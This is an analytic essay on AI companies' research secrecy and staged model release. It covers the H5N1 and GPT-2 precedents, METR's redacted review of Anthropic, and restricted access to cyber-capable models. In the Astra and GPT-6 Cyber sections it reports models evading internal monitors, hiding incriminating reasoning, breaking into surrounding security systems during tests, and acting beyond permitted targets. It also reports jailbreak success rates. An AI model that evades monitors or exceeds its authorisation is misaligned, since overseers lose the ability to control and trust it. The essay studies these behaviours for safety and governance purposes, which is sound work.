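In 2011, two groups of virologists were studying whether H5N1 bird flu could evolve to spread between people. The World Health Organization had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases since 2003. Nearly 60% of those patients had died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another.

Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the genes of a bird flu virus and then passed it repeatedly between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Eventually the virus spread through the air between cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a mutated bird flu protein with the virus from the 2009 flu pandemic, and the hybrid also spread through the air. None of the ferrets that caught either virus through the air died.

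The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had never made such a request. Officials would give the missing details to scientists who needed them to protect public health.

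Fouchier and Kawaoka replied that health workers needed to know the mutations to look for them in infected birds. Critics doubted that anyone was testing enough birds for this to give useful warning. The board's request also came after Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September, so other virologists already knew that it was possible.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced they would pause such experiments for 60 days to allow time for discussion. In February, experts at a WHO meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Nobody had found a practical way to give the details only to people who needed them.

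The advisory board then considered revised versions of the papers and changed its advice in March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The researchers' pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. By the time it ended in January 2013, people were arguing less about whether to publish such experiments and more about whether to do them. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked scientists who already had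 funding to stop voluntarily. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and began requiring a review of each such project before funding it.

Nobody is known to have misused the two papers, but that doesn't prove that publishing them was right, because one misuse could have been catastrophic. The clearer lesson is that the review came too late. By the time the advisory board saw the research, the viruses existed and other people had read the manuscripts, so the board could only ask journals to omit details. A review before funding can stop the experiment. An AI company that first considers secrecy when a paper is ready to publish has the same problem, because by then dozens of employees may know the method and some of them may soon work for a rival.

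### GPT-2 and what followed

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a paper about the model but released only the smallest of four versions, without the training code or data. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

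OpenAI and its outside partners used the nine months to study the risks. They found that people often considered GPT-2's text credible, and OpenAI built a detector that could identify about 95% of the full model's output. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The secrecy had already failed by then. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates, published their own copy of the full-sized GPT-2. They estimated that anyone could repeat their work for about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's refusal to release the model had also made it famous, much as Bostrom had observed that a censored book often gains readers. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

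GPT-2 was much too weak to do great harm, so the critics were largely right about the danger. But the delay had few drawbacks and produced some useful research. It also showed that such a delay can be short when the method is public and the computing is affordable. A frontier model now costs far more to reproduce, so keeping its weights secret should protect it for longer. The methods behind it are harder to keep secret than the weights, because employees who leave the company still know them.

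OpenAI has since become more secretive, and not only for safety reasons. It published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020 but never released the model's weights. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time.

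### What the companies say about publishing research

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share safety research. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. In 2022, Google DeepMind described an internal committee that met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations.

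In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish papers. According to current and former researchers, the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and they had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, though a person close to the company denied that it blocks papers about security flaws.

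A secret review can easily hide that a finding was withheld to avoid embarrassment, which isn't a safety reason. If the reports are right, someone reading DeepMind's published papers would get too favourable an impression of Gemini and have no way of knowing it. A fixed embargo on innovations is less harmful because the findings eventually come out. But as AI progress speeds up, a six-month embargo keeps findings from rivals for a larger part of each model generation.

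None of the three companies appears to have published its current procedure for reviewing research, so outsiders can't tell who decides, which reasons for secrecy count, how long a delay can last or whether a researcher can appeal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) does explain that the company keeps some safety information private because it would help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Anthropic's solution is to show the information to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

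### METR's redacted assessment

METR tested that solution in its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. In November 2026, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

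METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz especially regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis. It would have helped outsiders judge whether progress was likely to keep accelerating, which is the main thing they need to know to decide how urgent a slowdown is.

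Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details might help its rivals move faster. This is plausible, because a rival that knew where Anthropic's methods had improved most would know where to put its own researchers, even without the details of any method. But the redacted evidence wouldn't necessarily have settled the argument. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Other experts, who weren't shown the evidence, might have read it differently.

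#### What the public version left out

Readers of the public version of Anthropic's August risk report could not see how uncertain the company was about how much AI had sped up its research. Anthropic wrote there that the speedup was substantial but had not yet reached double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a doubling. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the speed had more than doubled. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

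Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress. After reading the private version, METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have admitted that a doubling was plausible without teaching rivals anything about how to train a model, so concern about speeding up other developers can't justify leaving it out, whatever Anthropic's reason was.

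A company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of a report instead of redacting it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk, so METR could see what the redactions hid from the public. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 report. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR didn't review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

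#### Parliament asks for a copy

In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White said the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, had given the same two reasons on X.

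Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but saw no reason to keep it from a committee doing essential scrutiny. Anthropic's reasoning added to Byrne's concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

The request for a confidential copy helps distinguish between Anthropic's possible reasons for withholding the evidence. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so showing it the evidence would speed up rivals only if somebody leaked or stole the copy. That risk is real, because a politician's office may be much easier to hack than an AI company. But White's letter doesn't mention it, and Anthropic could reduce it by letting a few members read the report in a secure room. If the company refuses that too, commercial secrecy will become the more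 likely explanation.

Anthropic can release sensitive figures when it wants to. Kaplan published the company's pretraining losses on the day it refused Byrne's first request, and OpenAI had already published its own. Both companies evidently thought the benefit to the public, or to their side of the argument, outweighed the drawbacks of disclosure.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He wants Congress to obtain the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would also help METR, which depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

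### What secrecy costs

Outsiders who can't see the evidence have to trust whoever did. METR took no payment from Anthropic and has a good reputation, but the next evaluator may be less careful. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell competent evaluators from friendly ones. A company that wanted an easy review could then hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

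Secrecy also slows the spread of safety methods. Cotra finds that competing developers learn about one another's safety work mainly from public papers, system cards and risk reports, because sharing detailed information privately is socially and legally difficult. Those documents rarely contain enough detail to copy a technique. Cotra adds that people who tried to set up private sharing between companies found it very difficult in practice. Keeping a monitoring method secret may therefore mean that several other developers go without it.

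Independent scientists also lose out, because they can't do much to influence safety standards without knowing what companies do now. Cotra expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed than company employees would, since a catastrophe would harm them like everyone else but they gain much less from fast progress. She doesn't ask for complete openness. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack published their methods but not the prompts they gave to the AI model that helped them, and Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators could.

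An AI company that keeps its methods secret still needs to pace its research, because rivals will eventually learn much of what it discovers. Bostrom makes a similar argument about military research. Secrets leak, perhaps faster when the leader is further ahead. If a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations faster won't increase its lead but will give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. It may therefore do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

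### A safety method that makes models more capable

The hardest findings to judge are safety methods that also improve capabilities. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in May 2023 by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one such method. They trained a model to judge every step of a solution to a maths problem, rather than only the final answer. Rewarding each step should be safer, because it encourages reasoning that people approve of and reduces the reward for reaching the right answer by a trick.

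Training on individual steps also produced a better judge. The researchers generated many solutions to each problem and had each judge pick the best one. The judge trained on individual steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers. OpenAI published the method together with 800,000 human ratings of individual steps.

A company that refused to publish anything useful to its rivals would have kept this secret, though the benefit to rivals was hard to predict. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried judging individual steps while developing its R1 reasoning model and found that the advantages didn't justify the extra computation.

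This example uses invented numbers to show what a company would need to estimate before publishing a method. Suppose a dangerous ability is 12 months away, a year of safety work halves the risk from it, and publishing the method would make every developer's capabilities research 10% faster. The ability would arrive about 33 days sooner, and the lost safety work would raise the risk by about 6.5%. Publishing would still make people safer if the method itself cut the risk by more than about 6%. If the method doubled the speed of research, the ability would arrive six months sooner, and the method would have to cut the risk by more than about 29%.

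Rivals might also discover the method themselves. If they would do so in three months, publishing a method that speeds up research by 10% would bring the ability forward by only about eight days, so a 2% cut in the risk would be enough to justify publishing. The safety benefit of publishing early would also be smaller, but rivals that copy a published method are more likely to adopt its safety features than rivals that reach the same performance on their own.

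The opposite case is a method that safety researchers discovered but that mostly makes training cheaper. It isn't safe to publish just because it is called safety research. If the company can separate the safety part from the rest, it can publish that part and withhold the rest. Otherwise, it can show the whole method to government testers and work with other developers' safety teams, as far as competition law allows. Publishing the results without the method is less protective than it seems, because rivals would learn that the method works and could look for it themselves.

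Whichever option it chooses, the company could follow METR's practice for redactions by disclosing that it is withholding something and whether its safety claims depend on the withheld material. It could also state which reason for secrecy applies and set a date for reconsidering, because that reason may lapse. The danger from attackers may end once a patch is widely installed, and a training method stops giving rivals an advantage once they discover it themselves.

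## Deciding which models to restrict or hold back

Although a company can't take back a research finding once its rivals have read it, it can withdraw a model as long as nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights. It can therefore give more people access to the model gradually, and revoke that access if something goes wrong.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

The table lists five choices, from most to least restrictive, and the evidence a company should have before making each one.

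| Choice | Who can use the model | Can the company reverse it? | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff and the company's own agents | Yes | The model stays within its limits, and the weights are hard to steal |
| Access for selected defenders | Approved organisations | Yes | The model attacks only the targets its users are allowed to test, and those users can protect their accounts |
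| Release with blocking safeguards | Anyone, but not for risky requests | Yes | Determined testers rarely get past the blocks, and ordinary work can continue |
| General release | Anyone, for almost any purpose | Yes | Attackers would gain little even without the blocks |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone, unsupervised | No | The model would still be acceptably safe after strangers had retrained it |

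A company can gather the evidence for the first three choices by testing the model and its safeguards. General release without blocks also depends on conditions outside the company, such as whether software makers have already patched the flaws the model can find. Releasing downloadable weights requires the strongest evidence, because the filters on the company's servers no longer apply and users can train away the model's refusals. The company also can't monitor the copies, or switch them off if somebody discovers a dangerous use a year later.

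### How Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Over a few weeks in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. VKTR reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The skill came with general improvements in reasoning and programming, so the company couldn't easily have left it out.

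Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme the company announced on 7 April instead of a general release. Eleven outside organisations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

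The partners searched their own code and open-source software, and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Many also used the model to write patches and to check new code before releasing it. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

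In the same 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic had therefore probably settled for a blunter safeguard than the one it wanted.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on the same day, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Programs called classifiers screen requests to Fable for risky subjects, which DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building cutting-edge AI. Fable can pass a flagged request to a weaker, less dangerous model, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5,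 which it offered to the Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers.

Anthropic expected Fable to fall back on the weaker model in under 5% of sessions. Most customers would hardly notice, but a security researcher might trigger the fallback repeatedly. Anthropic also reported that its testers had found no universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards on almost any subject. That is reasonable evidence for a public release, though attackers have much longer to look for one than the testers did.

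On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because the US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not have withdrawn access this way if it had published the weights. It has since released newer versions of both models, and in October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work.

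### What OpenAI required before releasing Astra

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical for hacking, so its release depended on the safeguards. OpenAI wanted them to protect against criminals who might use the model and against the model attacking something without permission.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one attempt in twelve still succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would probably succeed within eight tries. OpenAI therefore added other safeguards. Separate classifiers screen for abuse, the model refuses more requests from accounts that look risky, and staff can respond to new jailbreaks at any hour.

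OpenAI adapted the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face attack, to test whether Astra would attack without permission. A model could try to solve its assigned task or break into the security systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had corrected a known fault, but weaker evidence about faults nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood.

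OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers let it use tools, and automatically stops work that looks unauthorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

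In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of flags alone can't show whether Astra behaved better or was better at hiding misbehaviour. Better behaviour is the likelier explanation, because OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors.

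OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to hacking. For release, it required the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Tests informed the decision, but somebody at OpenAI still had to judge how much risk was acceptable.

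### GPT-6 Cyber

Blocks like these also hinder defenders. By August, many had run into high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). To address this, OpenAI trains separate models for vetted security workers. The latest, GPT-6 Cyber, is a version of Astra and OpenAI's fourth cyber model of the year (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*). OpenAI gives it the same Critical rating.

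OpenAI offers these tools through a programme called Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, while Daybreak Red also allows simulated attacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of Red customers on 5 November and planned to offer it to the rest within weeks. By default, customers must use approved networks to connect their own software to the model. OpenAI also requires more identity checks and tighter account security (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

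Researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers. These exploits could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine full control of it. A similar study in July with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many.

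Most of this ability may come from Astra itself. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber was better than Astra at most security tasks, but the security company Irregular rated the two about equal except on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, approved customers mainly gain fewer refusals.

So it is important that the model attacks only what its user has permission to test. In a new version of OpenAI's trap, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs when it had no safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In a group of about 1,200 agents, the size of the one on July's message board, that would mean about one agent breaking the rules instead of about 66. With the safety instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. But one agent was enough to start that message board, so even a very low rate may be too high when agents can recruit one another.

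### How long a head start lasts

Defenders keep their head start only while the restriction holds, and restrictions may fail. Project Glasswing came under scrutiny in its first month after reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. Even when a restriction holds, other developers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

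If the best Chinese models still trail the American frontier by about seven months, as Epoch AI estimated in January, one of them will match Astra around April 2027, though that date is only a rough guess. Many of these models have downloadable weights, so no company could then control who uses them.

Attackers are already using weaker models. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

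The centre's findings can support either side. Attackers don't seem to be using anything like Astra's full abilities, as one would expect if the restrictions were working. But they may not need a better model while so many organisations neglect basic security. Either way, tighter limits on the strongest models would have done little about this autumn's attacks that used open models. Better checks on who is using an account could help with the resold access.

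Legitimate businesses use Chinese open models too. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on 20 November that American companies were adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes the chairs' warning that using these models is a security risk and that removing them later would take years.

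The chairs recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A ban might make contractors less dependent on China, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading the same weights. American open models could also reduce that dependence, but attackers could use any model strong enough to win customers back. A developer therefore needs to test how dangerous an open model could become after retraining, whichever country it comes from.

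The benefit of a head start also depends on how fast defenders can fix the flaws they find. Suppose they find 10,000 flaws at once, can fix 1,000 a month and have six months before attackers get a similar model. They would still have 4,000 left to fix when attackers get it. Finding flaws faster wouldn't help, but fixing them twice as fast would let defenders finish a month early. Anthropic plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and patching them.

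How far the patches have spread also matters. Johnson reports that the software's owners had patched all the flaws GPT-6 Cyber found, while Riley reports that Mozilla had released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws. But a patch protects only the people who install it. According to VKTR, Mythos Preview could turn a published vulnerability's reference number into a working exploit in under a day, for less than $2,000. Anyone who waits a month to update would be exposed to exploits from a similar model for most of that month.

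A head start helps less in biology than in software, because a software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Restrictions on a model that could help someone design a pathogen would have to last longer to do as much good, and seven months would rarely be enough.

### Harm before release

Restricting a model's release does not prevent the harm it can do inside the company that built it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack and has since deactivated it. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, customers were using a better-protected system than the company's own testers were.

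An unreleased model can also help build its successor, so some proposals for pacing AI development limit internal use. If thieves steal the model's weights, they have the same access to it as if the company had released them openly.

OpenAI accepts much of this. It applied its safeguards against unauthorised action to Astra's internal development as well as to the model's release. It encrypts saved copies of the weights, and Astra-class models now have to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally. It also decided separately when to train and when to release. In July it had paused a large reinforcement learning run for future versions, and it restarted that run on 28 August, six days before Astra's release.

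The release decision still matters because a company can supervise a few thousand employees fairly closely, but a public model may have many millions of users, some of whom will try to misuse it. Before using a model internally, a company needs evidence that the model will stay within its limits. Before releasing it, the company also needs evidence that outsiders can't easily misuse it.

### Who gets access

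Selective access also gives a few companies a great deal of power, because they decide who may use the best tools for finding security flaws and, in effect, whose software gets fixed first. Several of Anthropic's first partners were already among the largest technology companies in the world. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but by June it had invited only about 200 organisations.

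AI companies have a financial interest in these decisions. Shao cites a forecast that the world would spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025, and OpenAI is counting on that market to increase its sales to businesses. Fable's restrictions on distillation and building cutting-edge AI might slow dangerous research elsewhere, but they also hinder Anthropic's competitors.

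Approved users also have to accept the company's terms. In October, OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some members worried that they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told Johnson that members could still refuse to let the company train on their work, and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse.

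The best argument for starting with large companies is that their repairs protect other people. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Giving Mythos to every small business at the same time would also give it to some attackers. Access has widened since April. Anthropic has added new tiers, and OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others.

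Competition helps as well. In their November proposal, which OpenAI published, Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Google has its own programme, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking. A hospital that one company turns down can apply to another. But all three companies are American, and June's export control order shows that a foreign hospital could lose access even if the company wanted to keep providing it.

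This justifies a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. Early access helps a software maker protect its users, but a company that only wants an advantage over its competitors would protect nobody else with it. A fair scheme would publish its criteria, explain refusals and set a date for reviewing each restriction. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and public organisations might eventually be the best host for large security projects like Glasswing. That body could also hear appeals from organisations that developers had turned down, but it could give them access only if the developers agreed or the law required it.
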